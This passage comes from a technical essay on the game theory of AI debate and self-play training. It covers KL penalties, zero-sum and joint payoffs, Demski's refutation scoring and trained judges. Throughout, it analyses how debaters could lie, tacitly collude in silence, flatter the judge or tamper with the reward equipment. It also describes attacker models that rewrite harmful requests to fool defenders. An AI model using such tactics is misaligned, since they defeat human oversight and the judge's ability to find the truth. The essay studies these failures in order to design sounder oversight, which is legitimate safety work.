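The left side is never negative, because *x\** guarantees at least the value of the game and *y\** concedes at most that value. The penalised equilibrium therefore has no more total drift than any equilibrium of the original game. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the equilibrium of the original game closest to the reference model.

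A penalty for drifting from a reference model can affect how often debaters lie in the game where each can be honest (H), lie (L) or tell the truth while checking for lies (C). C beats L every time but loses 0.2 to H, and a debater can lie in up to one debate in six at equilibrium. Suppose the reference model plays H 94 per cent of the time, L 5 per cent and C 1 per cent. With a tiny penalty, the debaters lie in about 5 per cent of debates. If the reference model instead lies half the time, they lie in one debate in six, the maximum. The penalty pulls debaters towards the reference model's behaviour, so it helps honesty only if the reference model is fairly honest.

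Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested how well a developer can use the reference to pick an equilibrium in five small zero-sum games, including a simple form of poker, whose equilibria are all known. When the reference started at the desired equilibrium and then moved with the learner, self-play ended an average of 0.007 from the requested probability. In one game, near the edge of the range, it landed near 0.19 when the request was 0.32, although the result was still an equilibrium. When the reference stayed fixed at a point that wasn't an equilibrium, a best reply could gain between 0.08 and 0.25. This method is hard to apply to AI debate because nobody has an honest equilibrium to start from.

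### Drift added up over a transcript

A debate has many turns, and training usually charges the debater for drift at each of them. The expected penalty is then

β × Σ over the debater's turns of (probability that the debate reaches the turn) × (drift at that turn).

The opponent's statements affect which turns the debate reaches, so each debater's penalty depends on both players' strategies. The game may therefore no longer be equivalent to a zero-sum game.

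Suppose two debaters simultaneously answer yes or no. If they agree, the debate ends in a draw. If they disagree, they play the E/G game, and the judge's verdict doesn't depend on which answer is true. The reference model says yes and no equally often but engages with flaws only 1 per cent of the time, and β is 0.02. By the formula, debaters who disagree each engage 99.6 per cent of the time and incur a penalty of 0.091. Their expected payoff from the verdict is zero, so each expects −0.091 from disagreeing and 0 from agreeing.

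Without the penalty, every pair of answers would be an equilibrium with a payoff of 0. With it, the debaters have a reason to agree, and there are three equilibria: both say yes about 99 per cent of the time, both say no about 99 per cent of the time, or both choose at random. If one debater follows the "yes" equilibrium and the other the "no" equilibrium, they argue in 98 per cent of debates, and either would gain by switching. The equilibria aren't interchangeable, so no zero-sum game has the same best replies as this one.

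One of the two agreements is on a false answer. The true answer can break this agreement only if its advantage in the argument outweighs the penalty for arguing. An advantage of 0.09, or winning about 55 per cent of the time, is enough here. With a larger penalty or a less argumentative reference model, the true answer would need a bigger advantage.

Perolat and colleagues restore the zero-sum property by adding the opponent's penalty to each player's payoff with the opposite sign. The first debater gets *z* − β*C*₁ + β*C*₂, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two debaters' total drifts, and the second gets the negative of this. The extra term does not affect best replies when each debater makes a single choice, but it does over several turns. In the yes/no example, an argument now subtracts 0.091 from each debater's payoff and adds 0.091 back, so neither has a reason to avoid one. The only equilibrium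 is for both to answer at random, as the reference model does.

Perolat and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique for sequential games in general by showing that certain learning dynamics converge to any equilibrium from any starting point, which would be impossible if there were two. *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) solves such a game from the last stage backwards, even if both players move at the same time within a stage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, do the same with an arbitrary reference model. Their description of the second player as maximising its own reward minus its own penalty is correct at any single step, but over several steps the second player also gains from the first player's later penalties.

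The opposite-sign rule therefore rewards a debater for making its opponent drift. Suppose a debater asks for a derivation in notation that the reference model rarely uses, and answering requires a drift of 20. With β at 0.02, the opponent loses 0.4 and the debater who asked gains 0.4, which is worth as much as winning 20 percentage points more often. A debater could easily use this tactic against an honest opponent who has to explain an unfamiliar truth.

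Perolat and colleagues also give a rule without this side effect. It divides the penalty at each turn by the probability that the opponent's choices lead there. Each debater's total penalty then depends only on its own strategy, so the game is again equivalent to a zero-sum game. But if the opponent's choices lead to some turn once in 10,000 debates, the penalty there is 10,000 times larger, which makes it very hard to estimate from samples.

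A developer could also penalize each debater once for the drift of its whole plan, instead of at each turn. This penalty, too, depends only on the debater's own strategy. *What game are we playing?* (2018) proves that, for a uniform reference, a suitably weighted sum of penalties at each turn has the same equilibrium as a penalty on the whole plan. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, had defined the unweighted version to model people who make mistakes at each turn, and Sokota and colleagues note that the two versions generally have different equilibria. Language models are usually trained with the unweighted version, because training adds up the penalty over the words the model actually wrote.

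### Solving the debate from the last turn back

When each debater's payoff is reduced by the unweighted penalty on its own drift, a debate still has only one equilibrium if it is finite, the debaters speak one at a time, and both can see everything said so far.

1. At the last turn, the speaker knows the expected verdict for each possible statement. The formula gives it exactly one best way to choose.
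2. This fixes what both debaters expect from every position just before the last turn. The speaker at the turn before that therefore also has exactly one best way to choose, and so on back to the start.
3. A Nash equilibrium only requires good play at positions that the debate can reach. But the first tiny bit of probability on an unused statement reduces drift at an unlimited rate, so every debater uses every statement that the reference model might make. The debate can therefore reach every position, and the solution in steps 1 and 2 is the only equilibrium.

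If the debaters in the yes/no example answer in turn, the second debater sees the first answer and agrees with it 99 per cent of the time. The first debater expects the same payoff from either answer and picks at random, like the reference model. The game now has one equilibrium, but in about half of all debates the first debater gives the false answer and the second almost always agrees.

The argument doesn't use zero-sum payoffs, so it holds for any payoffs the judge assigns. For the same reason, its conclusions are weaker than those of the zero-sum theorems. An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its payoff, because an opponent willing to accept a lower payoff can steer the debate towards turns that reduce both debaters' payoffs. The argument also fails if debaters keep private notes from one turn to the next, because a speaker no longer knows its exact position in the game. And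 it assumes that a debater can set its probabilities separately at each position, while a neural network uses the same weights at all of them.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a two-turn game. An attacker model rewrites a request to fool a defender model, the defender replies, and each model incurs a KL penalty for drifting from its own reference model. The paper solves the defender's turn first and concludes that the game has a unique equilibrium, although it isn't zero-sum. This solution lets the defender's reply depend on the original request, which the defender doesn't see in training. If the attacker could turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same prompt, the best reply would depend on how often the prompt came from each, and the defender's turn could not be solved separately from the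 attacker's. The judge penalises attackers that change the meaning of the request, which should make such cases rare.

### One cost that both debaters pay

Some penalties apply equally to both debaters, such as one based on how unusual the whole transcript is. The game is still equivalent to a zero-sum game if the shared penalty is the sum of one part that depends only on the first debater's strategy and another that depends only on the second's.

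Suppose that in the E/G game each debater's payoff falls by 0.15 for every debater who engages, or by 0.3 if both do. Engaging still yields 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 more than glossing over, whatever the opponent does, so (E, E) is the only equilibrium. Now suppose instead that each debater's payoff falls by 0.3 if either engages.

| | Second debater: E | Second debater: G |
|---|---|---|
| **First debater: E** | −0.3, −0.3 | −0.1, −0.5 |
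| **First debater: G** | −0.5, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent engages, the penalty applies anyway, so engaging is better (−0.3 against −0.5). If the opponent glosses over the flaws, engaging wins 0.2 but triggers the penalty of 0.3, so glossing over them is better (0 against −0.1). Both (E, E) and (G, G) are therefore equilibria, with payoffs of −0.3 and 0 for each debater. In a third equilibrium, each debater engages a third of the time and gets −0.17 on average. The equilibria are not interchangeable, because if one debater plays E and the other plays G, either would gain by switching alone.

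A common penalty of *k* creates this problem once *k* reaches 0.2, the gain from engaging alone. Below 0.2, a debater would still break a tacit pact of silence. At 0.2 it would be indifferent, and above 0.2 it would lose by doing so.

Taking turns doesn't help. If the second debater sees the first one's move, it engages if the first engaged and glosses over if the first glossed over. The first debater gets −0.3 from engaging and 0 from glossing over, so it glosses over. In another Nash equilibrium, the second debater threatens to engage whatever the first does, so the first engages too. But the threat isn't credible, because carrying it out after the first debater has glossed over would lower the second debater's payoff from 0 to −0.1. Backward induction therefore leaves only (G, G), in which neither debater exposes the other's flaws.

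### One network in both roles

Many self-play systems use one network for both players and tell it in the prompt which role to play, so how training credits each statement matters a great deal. Policy gradient, a common method, makes a statement more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on two-player games, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, and weights each role's statements by that role's own result. In a debate with a winner, this method gives the winner's statements a weight of +1 and the loser's a weight of −1, and the network learns from both.

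If every statement received the sum of both debaters' results instead, its weight in training would be 1 − 1 = 0. Only the KL penalty would be left, and training would push the network back towards the reference model. This happens because the total payoff is always zero when a network plays a zero-sum game against itself. A network that always engages and one that always glosses over both get 0 against themselves, so the total can't be used to tell which is better. Each role therefore has to treat the other's statements as fixed while it learns.

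Kuba and colleagues avoid this mistake even though they add the training losses of their two roles together. Each loss contains only the statements from its own role, weighted by that role's own reward, so adding the losses combines two separate updates without cancelling the rewards.

The SPIRAL system also keeps a separate running average of past results for each role and subtracts it from the reward. Otherwise a role with a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, would be rewarded for that advantage. Without the separate averages, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty "thoughts" before each move.

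Paulus and colleagues argue that their attacker and defender should not share a network because a model that can write harmful prompts is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also worry that the two objectives interfere, for instance if the attacker learns to refuse to attack. Their argument is weaker in debate, where both roles involve the same task and the debaters' knowledge should match. It still applies in part, because a network that practises defending false answers gets better at it in every role.

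### Added rewards in self-play training

Developers who justify self-play with zero-sum theory often add other rewards. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, in which one network both writes attacks and defends against them. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the pure zero-sum game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could always send it and hold the defender to −1, but the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything.

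The actual training adds rewards for writing in a set format and, for the attacker, for keeping the request's original intent. Liu and colleagues interpret these as constraints on the strategies each player may use, so the underlying payoffs are still zero-sum. On this reading, the extra rewards approximate the constraints more closely as the rewards' weight grows.

This justification has a gap, because their proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, and one of their example constraints forbids refusing harmless requests. The proof still works if a permitted defender can answer harmless requests safely and refuse all harmful ones, but this assumes that the defender can tell the two apart.

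Solving the game from the last turn back gives a more direct argument. Self-RedTeam has only two turns, and each role has a KL penalty, so the game has one equilibrium whatever the weight of the extra rewards. If we leave out the format rewards, the formula also caps the odds of an unsafe response to any prompt at the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−1/β). With β at 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues use, and rewards on the scale of their theorem, this factor is about 10⁻⁴³. The practical risk therefore comes from training, which the theorem doesn't cover and which uses only a small fraction of possible prompts.

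In some of Kuba and colleagues' self-play runs, the role that follows instructions learned to answer most of them with Python code, because the reward model gave such answers high scores. They therefore added a score for the quality of the exchange to both roles' rewards, and acknowledge that this makes the game "no longer zero-sum". The score depends on the instruction and the answer together, so it doesn't split into separate parts for each role. Self-play could then continue almost indefinitely without breaking down. The quality score had little effect on the final model, which beat the original in 40.6 per cent of comparisons when trained with the score and 40.1 per cent when trained without it. An unchanged model would win a third, lose a third and tie the rest.

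Paulus and colleagues object to a zero-sum reward. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They think this is too easy and would leave the defender poorly trained against real attacks. Instead, they reward the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so gibberish earns the attacker nothing. Debate avoids this problem more simply because the judge compares the two debaters' arguments, so a debater gains from its opponent's gibberish only if its own case is better.

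## Partial credit and joint penalties

Instead of naming a winner, the judge can split points between the debaters, call a draw, mark each side's mistakes, or penalise both sides when a debate makes no progress. Some of these rules keep the game zero-sum, but others let the debaters gain or lose together, which gives them a reason to challenge each other less.

### Scores that still add up to zero

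Suppose the judge divides 100 points between the debaters according to how convincing each one was. Subtracting 50 from each debater's points makes the payoffs add up to zero, so all equilibria still have the same payoff and remain interchangeable. Allowing draws also preserves these properties, as long as a draw is worth exactly halfway between a win and a loss. Football leagues don't meet this condition, because a win earns three points and a draw earns each team one, so a drawn match awards two points in total instead of three.

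The condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the judge may answer "I don't know", in which case both debaters get a reward of 0. This is a fair draw if a win scores +1 and a loss −1, but if a win scores 1 and a loss 0, both debaters get the same reward as a loser.

The judge can also mark the debaters separately, for example by taking off a point for each factual mistake. If both make mistakes, both lose points, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The developer can restore the zero-sum property by crediting each debater's lost points to the opponent, which turns scores of *s*₁ and *s*₂ into payoffs of *s*₁ − *s*₂ and *s*₂ − *s*₁. Feature debate's score works this way, because a debater gains from the error in the opponent's answer. As with KL penalties credited to the opponent, a debater may then earn points by leading the opponent into mistakes, perhaps by moving the debate to an obscure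 subject.

Taking the difference also cancels any equal amount added to both debaters' scores. If the judge gives each debater the same bonus for a clear debate, *s*₁ − *s*₂ doesn't change. A zero-sum rule therefore can't reward the debaters for doing well as a pair.

Two zero-sum rules can still favour different behaviour. Suppose that, against a particular opponent, a careful case always gets 60 points, while a sensational one gets 95 in half of debates and 40 in the rest. If the debater with more points simply wins, the careful case is better, because it wins every debate and the sensational one wins only half. If the points themselves are the reward, the sensational case is better, because it averages 67.5. Partial credit can therefore change which strategies are optimal, even though it preserves the theorems about equilibrium payoffs.

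### When both debaters can lose

In 2020, Kovařík argued that debate needs fully opposed rewards, because a debater will expose the other's flaws only if it gains from doing so. He warned that two well-meant changes could remove this incentive: penalising both debaters if the debate is inconclusive, and rewarding both if both propose a good solution. He thought such changes would probably improve ordinary discussions between people.

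In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would increase the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent, but it would also create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík doesn't say how to combine the figures. On one reading, the debate starts out even, the judge ends up confused 10 per cent of the time, and the debater wins 55 per cent of the remaining debates. Staying silent is worth 0, and pointing out the flaw is worth

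- 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.09 if confusion counts as a draw
- 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01 if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

The debater therefore points out the flaw under the draw rule but keeps quiet under the joint penalty. On another reading, the debater wins 55 per cent of all debates, counting the confused ones in the total, and loses 35 per cent outright. Pointing out the flaw is then worth +0.2 with a draw and +0.1 with a joint penalty, so the debater should speak up either way. Kovařík's conclusion depends on the first reading or on a flaw that is harder to explain.

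More generally, suppose that pointing out a flaw confuses the judge with probability *c*, in which case each debater loses *k*, and otherwise gives an expected payoff of *a*. The debater gains by pointing it out only if (1 − *c*)*a* > *ck*. With a 10 per cent chance of confusion and a penalty of 1, the debater has to win more than 55.6 per cent of the debates that the judge can follow. With a penalty of 0.5, Kovařík's debater would have an expected payoff of +0.04, so it would point out the flaw.

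Suppose that both debaters have noticed such a flaw, and that each attempt to explain it has an independent 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. Under the joint penalty, a debater facing a silent opponent gets 0 by staying silent and −0.01 by speaking up. If the opponent speaks up, the debater gets −0.19 whether or not it speaks up too. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both stay silent and get 0, and one where both speak up and get −0.19. Training is unlikely to stay at the second, because silence is the better choice if the opponent is even occasionally silent. Under the draw rule, speaking up is better by 0.09 whatever the opponent does. A KL penalty that both debaters share can create the same kind of problem as the joint penalty.

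Joint rewards work in much the same way. If both debaters get a bonus when both answers are good, a debater that exposes a flaw in the opponent's answer loses its own bonus. With a bonus of 0.3, it will not point out a flaw if doing so would gain it less than 0.3.

There is still a good reason to want a joint penalty, because draws help a losing debater who confuses the judge. Suppose a debater expects a payoff of −0.6 but can confuse the judge half the time. Confusion raises its payoff to −0.3 under the draw rule but lowers it to −0.8 under a joint penalty of 1. No zero-sum rule removes this temptation. If the first debater would get *v* from a clear debate and *t* from a confused one, it gains from confusion when *t* is larger than *v*, and its opponent gains when *t* is smaller. But whenever one debater gains from confusion, the other loses the same amount and has a reason to clear it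 up. The zero-sum rule relies on that debater being able to do so.

Cooperation has done better than debate in at least one experiment. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the shared goal of finding the right answer to a question on which they disagreed. In each round, both models looked for the source of their disagreement, and then each either kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped once they agreed or ran out of rounds, and a weaker judge gave the final answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after debates in which each model had to defend its original answer.

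Jiang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. The judge almost always accepts an answer that the two AI models, called consultants, agree on. When they disagree, the judge has to choose, and a very weak judge does no better than chance. Consultants always disagree in debate, but when they cooperate they often agree first. The risk is an "agreement trap", in which they agree on the wrong answer and the judge accepts it. Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation does better than debate if the judge is weak enough and the consultants' confidence is reasonably accurate.

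Their result doesn't refute Kovařík's argument, which concerns systems trained to maximise a reward. The consultants got their shared goal from instructions, which Jiang and colleagues assume they generally follow. If a developer instead trained the consultants and rewarded both whenever the judge accepted their agreed answer, agreeing on a false answer could also be an equilibrium.

### Paying for each refutation

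Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a joint scoring rule designed to make liars give up. The proposal assumes that for every misleading argument, there is an explanation of what is wrong with it that a person would accept.

1. One debater proposes an answer.
2. The debaters take turns to reply. After each turn, the debate may end at random, and it also ends when neither has anything to add.
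3. After each turn, a person judges the new statement as if nobody will refute it. A convincing refutation of the previous statement earns +1 and costs the opponent 2. A concession or an unconvincing statement earns 0.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 note. One system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The second system gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, so the first gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second concedes, and both finish with −1. Each refutation lowers their combined score by one point, so the game isn't zero-sum.

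Demski pays for each turn because a judge who only picks a winner at the end gives a losing liar no reason to stop. He then needs the penalty to be larger than the reward. Suppose a refuted debater lost only 1. A false refutation would earn +1 and lose 1 if the opponent replied, so the liar would break even at worst. If the debate ended with probability *p* before the reply, the liar would expect 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, which is a profit. With a penalty of 2, the liar expects

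1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half. Conceding earns 0, so a debater who has run out of honest replies should concede.

This calculation assumes that the opponent always refutes a false statement if it gets the chance. If it does so with probability *h*, a false refutation is advantageous whenever (1 − *p*)*h* is below one half. For example, when the debate has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each turn, lying is advantageous if the opponent would refute fewer than 56 per cent of lies.

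The penalty also affects honest critics, because their opponents may answer with a convincing lie. Suppose a truthful refutation convinces the judge in 80 per cent of all cases, and the opponent then overturns it in 30 per cent of all cases. For a false refutation, the figures are 60 and 50 per cent. The table shows the average payoff of each refutation.

| Penalty for being refuted | Truthful refutation | False refutation |
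|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The penalty must be between 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 to encourage truthful refutations and deter dishonest ones, so Demski's choice of 2 works here. A penalty of 1 would reward both kinds of refutation, and a penalty of 3 would deter both. If lies overturned truthful refutations 45 per cent of the time instead of 30, a penalty of 2 would deter truthful critics as well. Demski roughly estimates that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, even when comparing the easiest lie with the hardest truthful refutation.

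### The equilibria of Demski's game

The game has an honest equilibrium in which both debaters refute only lies and concede otherwise. The first debater gives a true answer, the second concedes, and both get 0. Demski acknowledged that there may be other equilibria. In the worst case, every statement, true or false, has some refutation that convinces the judge. The debaters are then in something like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where either can gain one point by making the other lose two.

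Suppose Alice speaks first, and *p* is below one half. In one equilibrium, Alice lies and would answer every objection with another convincing refutation, so Bob never objects. Both get 0, as in the honest equilibrium. In another, Bob refutes whatever Alice proposes, and she concedes because he would also refute any reply. If the debate lasts long enough for Bob to speak, he gets +1 and Alice gets −2. The equilibria have different payoffs, and their strategies aren't interchangeable. If Alice plays her strategy from the first and Bob plays his from the second, they keep taking points from each other until the debate ends at random.

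Rohin Shah, who debated the proposal with Demski in the comments, argued that the new payoffs were unnecessary. Under Demski's own assumption, an honest debater can answer every lie. If chains of refutations also end soon enough, the honest debater gets the last word and wins an ordinary zero-sum debate, so honesty is the only equilibrium. A dishonest debater may keep arguing without winning. Demski's rule can do worse than ordinary zero-sum debate, because a critic who expects a false reply will concede to a lie. Shah also objected that if every statement has a convincing refutation, no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes truth from lies.

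Demski accepted most of this. He agreed it was "really bad" for a debater to concede to a lie, and that his rule therefore needs the chance of a successful false reply to be below 50 per cent in every case. He edited the post to say that it gives little reason to prefer payoffs that aren't zero-sum. He still thought lies might be harder to find during training than truthful refutations, even if convincing lies always exist. But he admitted that this would already give liars a reason to stop, so it would take a "pretty weird" situation for his payoffs to help.

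Demski also wanted a developer to be able to penalise either debater for dishonesty, if someone invented a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network. He worried that such penalties would hold up training in ordinary debate, because one side is supposed to lie. This is a problem if the rules assign the debaters opposite answers, but under the 2018 rules both may give the same true answer and draw. Demski conceded that this is an equilibrium, but considered it a very weak one, because a debater who expects to be able to tie by lying has no reason to be honest. A penalty for detected lies would give the debater a reason. If the developer also added the same amount to the opponent's score, the game would remain zero-sum, so using the tool doesn't require Demski's payoffs.

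Another commenter raised the usual objection that debaters might collude in a game that isn't zero-sum. Demski replied that this treats training too much like a negotiation between people. He argued that systems that learn from immediate rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma will defect, although he granted that a system with goals of its own might learn to collude. His reply works for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in his own game, conceding is the best choice for a critic acting alone when convincing lies are plentiful. Training on immediate rewards could therefore lead critics to stay silent without any collusion.

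### Opponents who both expect to gain

Debaters in a zero-sum game have nothing to bargain over, because any plan that helps one hurts the other equally, and shared signals don't change this. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace a version of this point to a 1974 article by Robert Aumann. In one of Aumann's games, which isn't zero-sum, private signals let each player expect a payoff of 5, while no equilibrium without signals gives either player more than 4.67.

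Zero-sum payoffs rule out such joint gains only if the debaters agree about probabilities. Aumann also considered random events whose odds people disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Suppose Alice thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance and Bob thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. If Alice pays Bob 0.55 now and he pays her 1 if the event happens, both expect to gain 0.05. Their payoffs add up to zero whatever happens, but their expected payoffs add up to 0.1. Any disagreement about the odds allows such a bet.

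Kovařík accepted this objection when a reader raised it in 2020. If one person believes something is chocolate and their enemy believes it is poison, both will be happy for the first person to eat it. Debaters could make a similar bet by steering the argument towards an issue on which each expects to win. This might help the judge if the issue is relevant and easy to check, but the debate could equally become a contest over which story the judge finds more moving.

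Differing beliefs can also lead both debaters to gloss over each other's flaws again, which the zero-sum rule is supposed to prevent. In the game where each debater either engages with the other's flaws or glosses over them, engaging alone earns 0.2. Suppose each debater wrongly believes it would win 65 per cent of the time if both glossed over the flaws. Each then expects 0.3 from glossing over them, more than the 0.2 from engaging. Both therefore gloss over them, although each one's actual expected payoff is 0.

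The distinction between zero-sum and other games still matters if the debaters' beliefs are close to the truth, although *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* suggests that it seems unimportant once each player acts on its own probabilities. If each debater's estimate of every payoff is within *d* of the truth, then by the earlier bound on small payoff changes, any equilibrium between them is an approximate equilibrium of the real game with slack 2*d*. An error of 5 percentage points in the chance of winning is an error of 0.1 in the payoff, so the slack is 0.2.

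It can also matter whether a debater knows what its opponent believes. In *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, Sorin and Zamir (1985) studied a repeated zero-sum game in which one player knows the payoffs but not the other's beliefs about them, and found that such a game doesn't have a value in general.

Trained debaters may also pursue goals other than their reward. Suppose that during training the judge presses a button to choose a winner, and a computer records the result. One debater could learn the goal of having the button pressed in its favour, while the other learns the goal of having a win recorded. Both goals lead to the same reward as long as the button and the record always agree, so training can't separate them. But if the debaters could ever tamper with the equipment, they could get the judge to press one debater's button while the computer recorded a win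 for the other. Both would achieve their goals, even though their rewards had added up to zero throughout training.

### Would two copies of one model disagree?

Kovařík replied that he had assumed the debaters were copies of one model, which would rule out most of these cases. The copies would start with the same beliefs and could only disagree if they diverged during the debate, which he didn't expect. He also argued that keeping a system from tampering with its reward is a separate problem, because it arises for any advanced AI system.

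Prasad and Nguyen (2025) partly test the claim about beliefs in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They had ten language models debate six policy motions on assigned sides, over three rounds of speeches. After each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet between 0 and 100. When each model debated a copy of itself and was told in the prompt that its opponent was equally capable, the average bet rose from 64.1 in the first round to 75.2 in the last. In 35 per cent of these debates, both copies ended with bets above 75.

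A 75.2 per cent chance of winning means an expected payoff of about +0.5, so the two copies together expected about 1 from a game whose payoffs add up to zero. Copies did agree more than different models, whose average bet rose from 72.9 to 83.3, with both sides ending above 75 in 61.7 per cent of debates. Telling the copies that their chance was exactly 50 per cent reduced disagreement further. Their average bet rose only from 50.0 to 57.1, and no debate ended with both above 75. Sharing weights therefore reduces disagreement, but having to argue for opposite sides is enough to make copies diverge.

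The experiment doesn't show that the copies would act on these beliefs. A debater that overestimates its chances equally for every plan will still choose the same plan, because the error cancels out when it compares them. Only uneven optimism, such as too much faith in an unchallenged argument, would change its choice. Prasad and Nguyen asked only about the overall chance of winning. Their models also hadn't trained against each other for a reward. A model that learns to predict the results of debates against itself should come to predict a 50 per cent chance of winning on average, since one copy wins and the other loses.

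Uniform optimism would discourage a pact to draw, because two debaters who each expect +0.5 from arguing won't settle for 0. But it would encourage them to let a gamble decide the debate if both were equally optimistic about the gamble.

Making the debaters copies of each other does less to ensure that their goals are opposed. Two copies that each want to beat the other have opposite goals. But suppose training has taught a model to want praise from the judge, because praise usually comes with a win. Two copies of that model can both get what they want by flattering the judge, and neither has a reason to interrupt the other.

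## A judge that is trained along with the debaters

The proofs so far treat the judge as a fixed part of the rules. Each possible judge assigns every debate a payoff and so defines its own zero-sum game with its own value. But developers can also train the judge, for example to be accurate on questions with known answers or to agree with human verdicts, which makes it a third player with its own goal. The debaters' payoffs still add up to zero, but this no longer determines the outcome, because their game changes whenever the judge does.

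### One payoff, two outcomes

Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and both debaters see the result but the judge doesn't. A second coin toss decides which debater argues for heads and which for tails. The debater on the true side has a photograph of the coin, and the judge can check that it is genuine. The other debater can only claim to be right. A debater gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the judge's payoff is the probability that its verdict is correct.

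This game has two very different equilibria.

- Nobody shows a photograph, and the judge picks a winner at random. A debater gains nothing by showing one, because the judge would ignore it. The judge gains nothing by looking for photographs that nobody shows. The verdict is right half the time.
- The debater on the true side always shows the photograph, and the judge rules for whoever shows one. The verdict is always right.

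Each debater is on the true side half the time, so each expects 0 in both equilibria, and the debaters' payoffs can't be used to distinguish them. The strategies from the two equilibria also aren't interchangeable, because if the judge looks for photographs while the debaters keep them hidden, the debater on the true side would gain by showing one. Payoffs can differ in other equilibria. If the judge always rules for the first speaker and nobody shows a photograph, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but the first speaker gets +1 and the second −1.

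The ambiguity comes from the judge. Once the judge and the sides are fixed, the debaters play a zero-sum game on each question, and every equilibrium of that game gives the same chance of a correct verdict. When the first debater is on the true side, its payoff is 0 with the judge that picks at random and +1 with the judge that follows photographs. Averaged over the random sides, its payoff is 0 with either judge.

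Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that debate with assigned sides always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are uninformative. They model debate as cheap talk, in which messages do not directly affect payoffs. Whichever judge the developer picks, the worst equilibrium is no better than letting the judge decide without a debate. They add that debaters may also reach an informative equilibrium. But the zero-sum theorem rules this out if both debaters know the answer and can send the same messages whatever the answer is. The payoffs depend only on the verdict, so the game is identical either way and has one value. With a fixed judge, every equilibrium then gives the same chance of a "heads" verdict whether the coin shows heads or tails. An argument can inform the judge only if it is easier to make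 when it is true, like the photograph or a quotation that the judge can look up. The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie assumes that debates contain such arguments.

### Who commits first

In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits to a strategy before the estimator does. When the judge learns, it matters most whether it commits to a strategy before the debaters do.

If the judge commits to a rule first, the accurate outcome is the only equilibrium. The judge can promise to rule for the debater who shows a photograph. The debater on the true side will then show one, so the judge can always be right and has no reason to commit to a rule that makes it right only half the time.

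If the debaters commit first, the result depends on whether the judge knows which debater is which. Suppose the judge does know, and the first speaker commits to showing half of its photographs while the second commits to showing none. When the judge sees no photograph, the second speaker is twice as likely to be right, so the judge rules for the second speaker. The first speaker then wins only a quarter of all debates and has an expected payoff of −0.5, compared with 0 if it had also stayed silent. The most it can get by showing photographs is 0, which requires showing all of them. Silence by both debaters is therefore an equilibrium.

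If the judge can't tell the debaters apart, it can't hold one debater's silence against that debater. The first speaker's expected payoff is then +0.25 for showing half of its photographs and +0.5 for showing them all, so silence is no longer an equilibrium.

| Who commits first | How often the judge is right at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The judge | Always |
| Nobody | Half the time, or always |
| The debaters, and the judge knows who is speaking | Half the time, or always |
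| The debaters, and the judge doesn't know | Always |

When nobody commits first, the silent equilibrium looks fragile, because a judge gains by following photographs if the debaters ever show one. But the equilibrium can survive if checking slightly lowers the judge's payoff. If checking lowers it by 0.05, for example, checking is worthwhile only when photographs appear in more than 10 per cent of debates, since each one raises the judge's chance of being right by 0.5.

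### Prover-verifier games

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, worked out how the order of commitment matters when there is only one debater. That debater, the prover, always argues for yes, while a weaker network, the verifier, learns to give the right answer. The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the players see the question.

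- In four versions, the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy. An ideal verifier can then choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, so an equilibrium need not involve checking anything.
- If the prover commits first and the question comes last, the prover does best by revealing nothing.
- If both commit at the same time and the question comes last, every reliable way of checking is an equilibrium, but a verifier that ignores the prover can be one too.
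- If the verifier commits before it sees the question and before the prover commits, the equilibria are exactly the reliable ways of checking. This covers the last two versions.

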